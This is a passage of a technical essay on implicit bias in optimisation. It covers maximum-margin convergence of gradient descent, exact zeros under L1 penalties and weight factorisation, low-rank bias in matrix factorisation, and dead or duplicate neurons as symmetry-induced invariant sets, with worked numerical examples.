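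The *margin* of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, which equals the lowest score divided by the norm of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent converges to the direction with the widest margin, even though the loss has no margin term.

This happens because of the exponential in the loss, which makes each example contribute to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−y(w·x)). When the norm of w is 10, an example at distance 1 from the boundary counts about 150 times as much as one of equal size at distance 1.5, and when the norm is 20, about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, only the nearest examples, known as *support vectors*, still matter. The starting point and early updates make up a vanishing share of w, so its direction approaches a sum of support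 vectors, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient.

Only the widest-margin direction can be such a sum, as Sutherland shows in a few lines. Rescale w so that every support vector has a score of exactly 1 and all other examples score more, and write w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the sum runs over the support vectors and each αᵢ is at least zero. Let v be any other vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Then

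w·v = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·v) ≥ Σ αᵢ = w·w.

Since w·v is at most ‖w‖‖v‖, v must be at least as long as w. Among vectors whose lowest score is 1, the margin is 1 divided by the norm, so the shortest vector has the widest margin.

Soudry and colleagues also found how the weights grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the widest-margin vector, scaled so that its lowest score is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for all datasets except a measure-zero set, and for those it grows no faster than log log t. The theorem holds for every starting point and every small enough step size. It does depend on the exponential tail of the loss: later work that Soudry and colleagues cite showed that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the widest margin.

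### Halving the error takes the square of the number of steps

The convergence is very slow. Suppose the training data are a positive example at (1, 1) and a negative one at (−1, 3). The widest-margin boundary through the origin is the vertical axis, so the target direction is (1, 0), which means that w₂/w₁ is exactly zero. With the exponential loss e^(−y(w·x)), which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores, the total loss is

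L = e^(−w₁)(e^(−w₂) + e^(3w₂)).

The expression in brackets is smallest when w₂ is −(ln 3)/4, or about −0.27, and gradient descent soon brings w₂ there. Each step also increases w₁ by an amount proportional to e^(−w₁), so w₁ grows like log t. The ratio w₂/w₁ shrinks only because w₁ keeps growing, since w₂ does not converge to zero.

With a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), the weights point 3.0 degrees away from the target after a thousand steps, 1.3 degrees after a million and 0.6 degrees after a trillion. Squaring the number of steps, t, roughly halves the error, because log(t²) is 2 log t. The loss is proportional to 1/t, so it falls by a factor of a thousand between a thousand and a million steps. Getting within a billionth of a radian of the target would take a number of steps with more than 100 million digits.

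Soudry and colleagues prove that these rates hold for almost every separable dataset, with the directional error shrinking in proportion to 1/log t and the loss in proportion to 1/t. They also trained a convolutional image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but its error rate on new images fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 percent.

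Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks, so rescaling the gradient can speed it up. Soudry and colleagues cite a method that does this, with an error proportional to log(t)/√t after t steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the error almost tenfold. With ordinary steps, this attractor would be of little use for a safety property that tolerates only a tiny directional error.

### The optimiser decides which margin grows

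"Widest" depends on how one measures the size of the weights. *Steepest descent* in a given norm compares all updates of the same size in that norm and takes the one that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the ordinary Euclidean norm. Other norms can give different limits from the same data and loss, even for a single positive example at (1, 2):

| Method | How it measures an update | Direction of each step | Equality in the limit |
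|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (1, 2) | w₂/w₁ = 2 |
| Sign descent | Largest change in any weight | (1, 1) | w₂/w₁ = 1 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of the absolute changes | (0, 1) | w₁/w₂ = 0 |

Gunasekar and colleagues showed that steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin measured in that norm for linear classifiers on separable data. For regression with squared loss, however, they found that steepest descent in some norms does not always end at the solution nearest its starting point in that norm, and that the end point can depend on the step size.

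Adam, an optimiser widely used to train language models, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so it resembles sign descent. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves more like gradient descent. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2026) observed both behaviours in a two-layer network trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. With the usual constant of 10⁻⁸, Adam first widened the margin that sign descent maximises. Later that margin narrowed, and the Euclidean one slowly widened. The change came only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷, and Tsilivis and colleagues think a typical run would end before then.

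Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, works on whole weight matrices. A matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. In its idealised form, Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all 1. This is steepest descent in the *spectral norm*, which is the largest singular value, and it maximises the corresponding margin in linear classifiers. Real implementations approximate this by dividing the gradient by its size plus a constant, typically 10⁻⁷, and then applying a polynomial five times.

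*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that in linear classification this practical version converges to the same direction as gradient descent. When the gradient is far smaller than the constant, dividing by their sum is almost the same as dividing by the constant alone, and the polynomial is almost linear for small inputs. Each update is then nearly a fixed multiple of the gradient. The remaining differences add up to a finite total, so a Muon run stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run while the weights of both grow without limit.

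Wu and colleagues give the example of a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Idealised Muon makes the two diagonal weights equal in the limit, while practical Muon, which includes a constant of one ten-millionth, makes one twice the other. Without the constant, one application of a simpler cubic polynomial gives a ratio of about 1.57, which matches neither maximum-margin solution. The constant can therefore determine which exact equality holds in the limit, although a run of ordinary length may stop before the constant has much effect.

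### Deep networks

The results for linear classifiers extend to many deep networks, but in a weaker form. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections have this property. Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent in any norm on such networks, in the limit of very small steps. They prove that once the network classifies every training example correctly and the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin for that norm never decreases. They also prove that if the direction of the weights converges, its limit satisfies the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* for maximizing the margin.

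KKT conditions are first-order conditions, like the requirement that the gradient be zero at a minimum. For gradient descent, they require the suitably scaled weight vector to equal a weighted sum of the output gradients for the nearest examples. In a linear classifier, meeting these conditions is enough to identify the widest margin. In a network, they may also hold at points where a small change to the weights would widen the margin, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) identified such cases. Sutherland still expects gradient descent to "usually" reach at least a local maximum of the margin.

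Even this weaker condition requires an exact equality for each weight. Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier work that used these equalities to reconstruct training examples from the weights of trained networks, which suggests that real networks can come close to satisfying them. But a network can have many KKT points, and the one it approaches may depend on its starting weights.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, obtain KKT conditions for idealised Muon and Adam without its stability constant, each with its own norm, assuming that the step size decreases over time and the direction of the weights converges. Weight decay can lead to similar points. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that homogeneous networks with large starting weights and small weight decay first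 reach the solution of a simpler model with fixed features, then move sharply to KKT points of a maximum-margin or minimum-norm problem.

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks whose departure from homogeneity becomes relatively small as the weights grow, including networks with skip connections and many common activation functions. Once the loss is small enough, the margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. Under further smoothness assumptions, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the homogeneous network that the original comes to resemble.

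In the theorem, the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/M), where t is the number of steps and M is roughly the number of layers. For a standard 50-layer image network without batch normalisation, M is 50, so squaring the number of steps would increase the norm by only about 1.4 percent. The theorem does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, and standard transformers use both. It also requires the network to classify every training example correctly, which is impossible for a language model if the same text has different continuations in its training data.

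The limit may also affect behaviour less than earlier training does. In experiments on small networks, Tsilivis and colleagues switched optimisers as soon as each network had fitted its training data. The switch changed the final margins but had little effect on accuracy on new data.

### The data and the norm set the target

Maximum-margin convergence is a clear exception to the premise that training produces a continuous distribution of results. With a small enough step size, the weights in every run converge to the same direction, wherever they start. Nobody has to specify that direction or add a penalty for deviating from it.

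However, the data and the norm determine that direction. In the example with a positive point at (1, 1) and a negative one at (−1, 3), the limit of w₂/w₁ is exactly 0. If the negative point moves to (−1.01, 3), the limit becomes 0.0025, so a design that needs a ratio of exactly 0 fails.

Symmetric data can make gradient descent converge to a direction that satisfies an exact equality the designer chose. Soudry and colleagues built a test dataset whose nearest positive examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with mirror images of both as the nearest negative ones. Swapping the two coordinates gives the same set of support vectors. Because there is only one widest-margin direction, the swap must leave it unchanged too, so w₁ and w₂ must be equal in the limit. In regression, gradient descent without weight decay could not produce this equality from a random start. Even here, a single example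 near the boundary without its swapped counterpart would usually break the equality.

Even when a classifier's weights converge in direction, it can label some inputs differently from the limiting classifier. Suppose it has a third weight for a feature that is zero in every training example. The gradient never changes this weight, so a weight that starts at 0.1 stays there. As the other weights grow, its share of the total shrinks toward zero, and the direction converges to one that ignores the feature. But if a new input contains only that feature, the sign of the third weight alone determines the label. Weight decay would shrink the weight, but in exact arithmetic its sign, and therefore the label, would stay the same after any finite number of steps.

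## Exact zeros under an L1 penalty

In the classification examples, a small change to one training example moved the exact value that training approached. An *L1 penalty* can keep a weight at exactly zero even when the data change within some range. It adds λ times the absolute value of each weight to the loss, where λ is a positive number the developer chooses. The update rule determines whether training reaches exactly zero, approaches it or keeps jumping past it.

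### Soft-thresholding

Suppose a model has one weight w, and the data alone would set it to a. With the penalty, the loss is

L(w) = ½(w − a)² + λ|w|.

The slope of L is w − a + λ when w is positive and w − a − λ when w is negative. If a is greater than λ, the slope is zero at w = a − λ. If a is less than −λ, it is zero at w = a + λ. For any a in between, the slope is positive everywhere to the right of zero and negative everywhere to the left, so the minimum is at the kink. The *soft-threshold* formula covers all three cases:

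w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

With λ = 0.5, a = 0.8 gives w = 0.3, but every a from −0.5 to 0.5 gives w = 0. If a is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the best weight is therefore exactly zero half the time, even though zero is a single point and has measure zero.

This also makes the target robust to small changes in the loss. Adding 0.02θ to the loss θ² moved its minimum from 0 to −0.01. Adding 0.02w to the loss here has the same effect as lowering a by 0.02, so if a was 0.3, the minimum stays at zero. The penalty λ|w − c| would hold the weight at another chosen value c in the same way. However, the L1 penalty also shrinks weights that should not be zero. When a is 2, for example, the minimum is at 1.5.

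A squared penalty, ½λw², does not produce exact zeros. The penalized loss is smallest at w = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only when a is zero. For a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, it is 0.2. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so even a weak gradient from the data moves the weight away. The L1 penalty has a slope of magnitude λ on both sides of zero, so a data gradient smaller than λ cannot move the weight off zero.

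### Landing on zero and jumping past it

*Proximal gradient descent* handles the two parts of the loss separately. Each step first takes an ordinary gradient step on the data term, and then applies the soft-threshold formula to the result with ηλ in place of λ, where η is the step size. *Subgradient descent* instead treats the whole loss as if it were smooth and uses the slope on whichever side of zero the weight happens to be. With a = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the two methods agree for two steps and then separate:

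| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgradient | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.375 | 0.0875 | −0.056 |

The proximal run stays at zero. The subgradient run settles into a cycle of about 0.371, 0.086 and −0.057. With a step size of 0.01, it keeps jumping, but only between about −0.002 and 0.008.

A proximal step sends every weight from −0.8 to 0.2 to exactly zero, because thresholding maps a whole interval to zero. A subgradient step reaches zero only from the two end points of that interval, which a random start has probability zero of hitting. Under the common convention that |w| has slope 0 at zero, even a run that landed there would move to 0.15 on the next step. Both methods use the same objective, with its minimum at exactly zero, so whether training reaches exactly zero depends on the update rule as well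 as the objective.

In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) found the same failure in *lasso* problems, which are linear regressions with an L1 penalty. They applied gradient descent and Adam directly to the penalised loss, and neither reached a sparse solution, meaning one with many zero weights, even with the best of four learning rates. They note that this approach has nevertheless been the popular way to use L1 penalties in deep learning.

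### Finding the right zeros in finitely many steps

With many weights, suitable algorithms find the correct set of zeros after finitely many steps and then keep it, even while the other weights are still converging. This result is called *finite identification*, and it requires a *non-degeneracy condition*. For every weight that is zero at the solution, the gradient of f, the data term of the loss, with respect to that weight must be strictly smaller than λ in size. At any solution, this size is already at most λ, so the condition excludes only the case where it equals λ.

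Nutini, Schmidt and Hare (2017), in *"Active-set complexity" of proximal gradient*, give a short proof. Let δ be the smallest gap between λ and the size of the gradient, taken over all the weights that should be zero. At the solution, a gradient step moves each of these weights by at most η(λ − δ), while thresholding removes anything up to ηλ. There is therefore some room to spare, and once the run is close enough to the solution, thresholding sets all of these weights to zero at every step. If the curvature of f lies between μ and K, with μ above zero, and the step size is 1/K, this takes at most

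(K/μ) · log(2K‖w₀ − w*‖/δ)

steps from a start at w₀, where w* is the solution. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, even a narrow gap adds few steps. In the example above, δ is 0.2 and the run needs three steps. If a were 0.499, δ would be 0.001 and the run would need ten.

According to *On the Interplay between Acceleration and Identification for the Proximal Gradient algorithm* (2019), any algorithm that converges and includes a proximal step finds the zeros in finite time under a similar condition. Nutini and colleagues also cite extensions of this result to non-convex losses, which neural networks usually have.

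When the condition fails, a run may never reach the solution, even when the solution is exactly zero. *On the Interplay between Acceleration and Identification for the Proximal Gradient algorithm* gives the example a = λ = 1. With a step size of 0.5, a run that starts above zero halves its distance to zero at every step and never arrives, but a run that starts slightly below zero reaches it in one step. In the one-weight problem, this failure occurs only when a is exactly λ or −λ, a set of measure zero, and runs reach exact zero for every a in the interval between them.

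### Gradient noise

Proximal steps do not guarantee exact zeros if the gradient comes from random batches. Poon, Liang and Schönlieb (2018), in *Local Convergence Properties of SAGA/Prox-SVRG and Acceleration*, show this with three weights and three training examples, each involving only one weight. The penalty has λ = 1/3, and the solution is (1, 0, 0). At the solution, the average gradient for the second weight is −2/9, which is smaller in magnitude than 1/3, so the full-batch method finds both zeros.

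If a stochastic step picks the second example, the gradient is −2/3 instead. The step moves the second weight from 0 to 2η/3, and thresholding removes only η/3, leaving the weight at η/3. The third example similarly moves the third weight to 5η/12. Two of the three possible choices therefore move a weight away from zero even though the full loss favours zero. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it reduces the movement and the threshold in the same proportion.

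The remedy is to make the gradient noise vanish as the run approaches the solution. Poon and colleagues prove that two methods that do this, SAGA and Prox-SVRG, find the zeros. Both combine each new gradient with stored ones. Averaging all past gradients can also work. *Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2016) proves that one such method identifies, in finite time and with probability one, the constraints that hold exactly at the solution. Plain stochastic subgradient descent lacks both noise reduction and a thresholding step.

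### Weight decay on two factors

Ordinary gradient descent can converge to the same zeros if the developer replaces each weight w with a product u·v and applies weight decay to both factors. The loss becomes

½(uv − a)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

Many pairs of factors u and v give the same product w, and weight decay favours the smallest pair. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, (u² + v²)/2 is at least |uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|. The smallest weight-decay penalty for a given w is therefore λ|w|, which is the L1 penalty. Earlier researchers had shown this equivalence in restricted settings such as linear models. Ziyin and Wang proved that it holds for general differentiable losses and for local as well as global minima, so the factors introduce no new bad minima. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) extends the idea to any loss with a mirror symmetry.

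The Hessian of the new loss at u = v = 0 has eigenvalues λ − a and λ + a. Both are positive when a lies strictly between −λ and λ, so the origin is an attractor inside the same interval that gives an exact zero under the L1 penalty. When a is outside the interval, one eigenvalue is negative, and the origin is a strict saddle that gradient descent almost always avoids.

Convergence is now gradual. With a = 0.3, λ = 0.5, a step size of 0.5 and both factors starting at 1, the product falls to 0.16 after one step, 0.013 after ten and about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ after a hundred. Near zero, each step multiplies the product by about 0.81, so it reaches zero only in the limit.

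In practice, the product in this example would be too small for a 32-bit number after 400 to 500 steps, and the computer would store it as zero. Developers rarely wait that long. Ziyin and Wang save time by stopping early and setting small weights to zero, with a cut-off of about 10⁻⁶ for linear models and 10⁻³ for neural networks. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, remove products below about 10⁻⁷ after training.

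Gradient noise is also less of a problem for factorised weights. Kolb and colleagues prove that once both factors, u and v, are zero, no batch can move either, because the gradient for each is a multiple of the other. In the three-weight problem of Poon and colleagues, suppose the two factors of the second weight are equal and small. A step on the second example multiplies both by about 1 + η/3, and a step on either of the other examples multiplies them by 1 − η/3. The shrinking steps are twice as common, so the weight tends to zero even though the gradients stay noisy.

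The two-factor version also works better in neural networks. Kolb and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of clothing, once with a direct L1 penalty and SGD and once with two factors per weight. They then removed the smallest weights from both. At 80 percent accuracy, the network trained with the direct penalty needed twice as many weights as the other. Ziyin and Wang removed all but one in every 500 weights from an image classifier with 11 million weights, and its accuracy stayed above 90 percent.

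### More than two factors

Kolb and colleagues show that splitting each weight into D factors, with weight decay on all of them, gives a penalty of λ|w|^(2/D). With three or more factors, the exponent is below 1 and the penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so zero is a local minimum whatever the data. The weight can therefore reach zero even when it should be nonzero.

For example, take three factors with λ = 0.5 and a = 3. The best weight is about 2.8. But near zero, the data gradient for each factor shrinks with the square of the factors, while weight decay shrinks only in proportion to them. If all three factors start at the same positive value below about 0.11, gradient descent with small steps takes the weight to zero and keeps it there. With two factors, any equal positive start would lead to a weight of 2.5. With more than two factors, zero therefore attracts nearby runs in every problem,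 even when the best weight is not zero.

A weight can also get stuck when it has to change sign. In *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a weight equal to y^K, where K is an odd number greater than one and the weight's target value is 1. If y starts at −1 and the step size is small enough, gradient descent never moves y past zero. Rescaling the gradient for each weight, much as Adam does, lets y cross zero. They also prove that weight decay is essential when the starting weights are large because it removes the part of them that training would otherwise leave in place, as it does in linear regression.

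Moderate depth still improves compression. In tests by Kolb and colleagues on a standard image classifier, the smallest networks within ten percentage points of the original accuracy kept one weight in 1,456 with three factors and one in 1,169 with two. The best competing pruning method kept one in 721. Using more than four factors brought no further gain and made training unstable. When the learning rate was too small, training did not produce a sparse network, so having the same minima as a sparse problem does not guarantee that a run will find them.

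In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) apply the method to groups of weights, so that all the weights in a neuron or attention head can go to zero together. They also prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the differences between the factors' squared sizes decay exponentially. Weight decay therefore makes equal factor sizes an attractor, as it did for w₁ = w₂ in the two-parameter example.

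The choice of optimiser can remove the zeros. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. *Coupled* weight decay adds the penalty to the loss, so the optimiser rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, and two factors still give an L1 penalty. *Decoupled* weight decay, which AdamW uses, shrinks the weights separately. Two factors then give a penalty proportional to |w|^(3/2), which is flat at zero and so produces no exact zeros. Under decoupled decay, the L1 penalty returns only as the number of factors goes to infinity.

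Sign descent takes steps of the same size however small the gradient is, so near zero the steps that fit the data no longer shrink with the factors, but the weight decay does. Jacobs and colleagues tested the prediction on a 50-layer image classifier, where AdamW made the weights sparser only with very deep factorisations and strong weight decay. A developer who replaces SGD with AdamW can therefore lose the exact zeros even with the same network and the same two factors per weight.

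## Low-rank weights and dead or duplicate neurons

When a developer splits a weight into two factors, weight decay can make zero an attractor. Similarly, when a developer splits a whole matrix into two factors and starts training close to zero, training tends toward matrices of low *rank*, which have few nonzero singular values, even without weight decay. A random square matrix has full rank with probability one, so the matrices of lower rank have measure zero.

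### Large singular values grow first

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case in which the training data give every entry of a symmetric target matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The model is UUᵀ, and U starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix. The problem then splits into a separate one for each singular value. Let σ be the target for one of them and s its current size. Then s is the square of a single weight w, and the loss is ¼(w² − σ)². Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, w changes at the rate −w(w² − σ). The rate of change of s is 2w times that, so

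ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

While a singular value s is much smaller than its target σ, it grows roughly in proportion to e^(2σt), so values with larger targets grow faster. If every s starts at α, a value with target σ rises sharply at about time log(1/α)/(2σ). Suppose α is one millionth and the targets are 2, 1 and 0. The first value reaches half its target at time 3.6 and the second at time 6.9. At time 5 they are 1.99 and 0.02, so stopping training then gives a matrix of nearly rank 1.

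The third value should be zero, and the equation for it becomes ds/dt = −2s². It takes until time 500,000 to halve, because the loss is as flat around zero as the θ⁴ loss discussed earlier. Training has hardly reduced the third value, so the final matrix is close to rank 2 mainly because that value started small.

Gradient flow cannot change the rank of U in finite time. The rate of change of U is some matrix times U, so over any finite period the flow multiplies U by an invertible matrix, which preserves its rank. The matrices of a given rank therefore form an invariant set, and a run that starts at full rank stays at full rank. The singular values appear strictly one at a time only in the limit as α goes to zero.

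The bias matters more when many matrices fit the data. Suppose a 2×2 matrix starts at one millionth of the identity, and the only requirement is that its first diagonal entry, x₁, plus half the second, x₂, should equal 1. The other two entries stay at zero throughout. Where the run ends depends on how many factors the model multiplies together:

| Number of factors | Final x₁ | Final x₂ |
|---|---|---|
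| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.999996 | 0.000008 |

With one factor, x₁ gains twice as much as x₂. With two factors, x₁ instead has twice the growth rate of x₂, so x₂ grows only a thousandfold while x₁ grows a millionfold. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves the general rule behind the table. With N factors, a singular value changes at a speed proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, multiplied by the slope of the loss in its direction. Adding factors therefore slows small singular values and speeds up large ones.

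Like the leftover from the starting weights in linear regression, the leftover x₂ does not shrink with further training once the loss is zero. A starting size a hundred times smaller makes x₂ only ten times smaller with two factors, but about a hundred times smaller with three. Li and colleagues similarly find that depth makes the low-rank bias appear at starting sizes closer to those that developers use.

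### The dispute over norms

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that a similar rule holds for products of two matrices. Here the norm is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, which is the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm. In one experiment, they reconstructed a 50×50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent started from small values recovered the matrix well, although nothing in the loss or the model limited the rank. The nuclear norm of the solutions was also close to the smallest possible.

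They proved the conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The 2×2 example above is such a case. As its starting values shrink to zero, the limit approaches x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which has the smallest nuclear norm, as conjectured.

Arora and colleagues doubted that the rule held in general. They showed that the same proof works for any number of factors, but in their experiments the number of factors changed the result. The task was to fill in a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from some of its entries. With many entries, training and nuclear-norm minimisation both recovered the true matrix, so the results did not distinguish between them. With fewer entries, training found matrices with a higher nuclear norm than minimisation did, but a lower *effective rank*, a smooth measure of how many singular values are sizeable. This tendency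 was stronger with three factors than with two.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) found a problem in which training does not minimise any norm. The problem uses a 2×2 matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The data require b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0, and leave a free. The nuclear norm is smallest when a = 0, where it equals 2.

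Gradient flow goes elsewhere from about half of all random starts. Razin and Cohen prove that the determinant ad − bc never changes sign if the factors start in balance, which small random starts roughly do. If the determinant starts positive, ad must stay above bc, so the absolute value of a must grow without limit as b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0. It exceeds 98 by the time b, c and d are all within 0.01 of their targets. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, while its distance from the nearest rank-1 matrix goes to zero. Since the determinant stays positive, the matrix does not have rank 1 at any finite time.

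This behaviour does not depend on the target for d being exactly 0. If the target is 0.01, a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with a value of at least 100 for a, so its solution is still far from the one with the smallest norm.

Li and colleagues refuted the original conjecture with a 4×4 example of their own, in which the smallest possible nuclear norm is 400 but gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization reaches a nuclear norm of 20,002. In their account, under some assumptions, training first approaches a good rank-1 matrix. If that matrix does not fit the data, the run is near a saddle and leaves it in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which raises the rank to 2. This continues until the matrix fits. Razin and Cohen likewise suggest that rank describes the bias better than any norm, a view that *Understanding Deep Learning via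 Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats.

Training does not always find the lowest-rank solution. Suppose the data only require both diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix UUᵀ to be 1. The all-ones matrix fits and has rank 1. Gradient descent changes the lengths of the two rows of U but not their directions, so the angle between them stays at its starting value. The off-diagonal entries end at the cosine of that angle, so a random start gives rank 1 with probability zero. Arora and colleagues constructed a similar case, in which changing two entries of the matrix would lower standard approximations to its rank and still fit the data.

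### How symmetry creates invariant sets

The invariant sets of low-rank matrices are one example of a wider pattern that also includes dead neurons. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs v·tanh(wx), where w is its incoming weight and v its outgoing weight. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for v is proportional to tanh(wx), and the gradient for w is proportional to v. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero for every training example, so the neuron stays dead. If only v is zero, the neuron can recover, because v still has a gradient.

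Duplicate neurons arise from a different symmetry. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. If the two neurons have equal weights, their gradients are also equal, so every gradient descent step keeps the weights equal.

Both cases follow from one argument about reflections. Suppose the loss is the same at any point and at its mirror image. Starting on the mirror, moving a small distance off it in one direction changes the loss by the same amount as moving equally far in the opposite direction. The slope across the mirror is therefore zero, so a gradient step that starts on the mirror stays on it. When the symmetry holds for each training example separately, this is true for every batch and every step size. Chen and colleagues extend the result to losses that are only approximately symmetric near the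 mirror. This extension covers dead neurons with activations such as ReLU and GELU, which output zero for an input of zero but lack the symmetry of tanh.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each has 2,000 of these sets for single dead neurons and 999,000 for pairs of duplicates. Low-rank weights follow the same pattern. In a product of two matrices, a rotation or reflection between the factors cancels out, so every direction in the hidden space has its own mirror, where that direction has no incoming or outgoing weights, much like a dead neuron.

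The architecture determines where these sets are. Moving one training example shifted the widest-margin direction, but new data cannot move the point where a neuron's weights are zero or the set where two neurons are equal. The data do affect whether training approaches these sets.

Some invariant sets never attract. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. As a result, gradient descent never changes the sum of the biases just before the softmax. Chen and colleagues include a set defined by this sum among their invariant sets, but a network that starts outside it never gets closer.

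### Weight decay pulls toward every mirror

Ziyin proves that strong enough weight decay makes each mirror optimal. Let θ be a point at distance r from the mirror, and let u be the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras, ‖θ‖² = ‖u‖² + r². With a weight-decay penalty of γ‖θ‖², moving from θ to u saves γr². The move lowers the total loss whenever

γr² > ℓ(u) − ℓ(θ),

where ℓ is the loss without the penalty. For any given point off the mirror, a large enough γ therefore makes its projection onto the mirror better. The theorem goes further. If there is a limit to how sharply ℓ curves downward, then above some value of γ every minimum of the total loss lies on the mirror.

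In the two-parameter example, any positive amount of weight decay is enough, because the loss does not depend on the difference between the parameters. In general, the guarantee can require far more. Ziyin's proof uses a γ large enough to make the total loss convex with only one minimum, which must lie on all the network's mirrors at once. In a tanh network, every hidden neuron would then be dead, and the output would be the same for every input.

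At ordinary strengths, whether weight decay makes a mirror attracting depends on the data, and the result can differ from one mirror to another. Take a single tanh neuron with squared loss ½(v·tanh(wx) − y)² and a penalty of (λ/2)(w² + v²), where y is the error left by the rest of the network, held fixed for simplicity. Near w = v = 0, the neuron acts like a weight split into two factors, so the same kind of threshold applies: the dead state attracts nearby runs only if λ is larger than the absolute value of the average of xy over the training data. Weight decay therefore tends to remove neurons whose input is only weakly correlated with the remaining error.

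### How gradient noise can kill a growing weight

SGD can move toward a mirror even without weight decay, and even where the full loss would push it away. Near a mirror, the slope of the loss across it is proportional to the distance from it. In the simplest case, each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the current batch's curvature across the mirror. This factor is random because h varies from batch to batch.

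Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight's average over all possible runs grows by 5 percent per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Over many steps, the two factors occur about equally often, so the weight shrinks to zero with probability one.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The average of log 1.6 and log 0.5 is about −0.11, so by the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the weight falls by about 0.11 per step over many steps. After 100 steps, the median weight is 0.000014 times its starting value, and fewer than 3 percent of runs have a larger weight than they started with. But the mean weight across runs has grown 130-fold, because the weights in a few runs have become enormous.

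These factors could come from SGD with a step size of 0.1 and two kinds of training example, one with curvature h = −6 and the other with h = 5. The average curvature is −0.5, so the full loss has a peak at zero. Gradient descent on all the data multiplies the weight by 1.05 at each step, which moves it away from zero, but SGD with one example per step converges to zero.

Ziyin's general test for cases with one direction across the mirror, like this one, is that the distance goes to zero when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. With a step size of 0.01, the factors are 1.06 and 0.95, so the average logarithm is positive and the weight escapes. Larger batches can also prevent collapse. With the original step size of 0.1, the weight still collapses when each step averages two or three examples, but it escapes when each step averages four.

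### The condition for collapse

Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition by treating SGD as a continuous random process. Their starting point is *geometric Brownian motion*, a standard model of stock prices:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here μ is the average growth rate, B is Brownian motion, and ζ sets the size of the noise, which is proportional to θ. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2. The −ζ²/2 term appears because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel, which also explains the gap between 1.05 and 0.8 in the example. When μ is less than ζ²/2, θ shrinks to zero.

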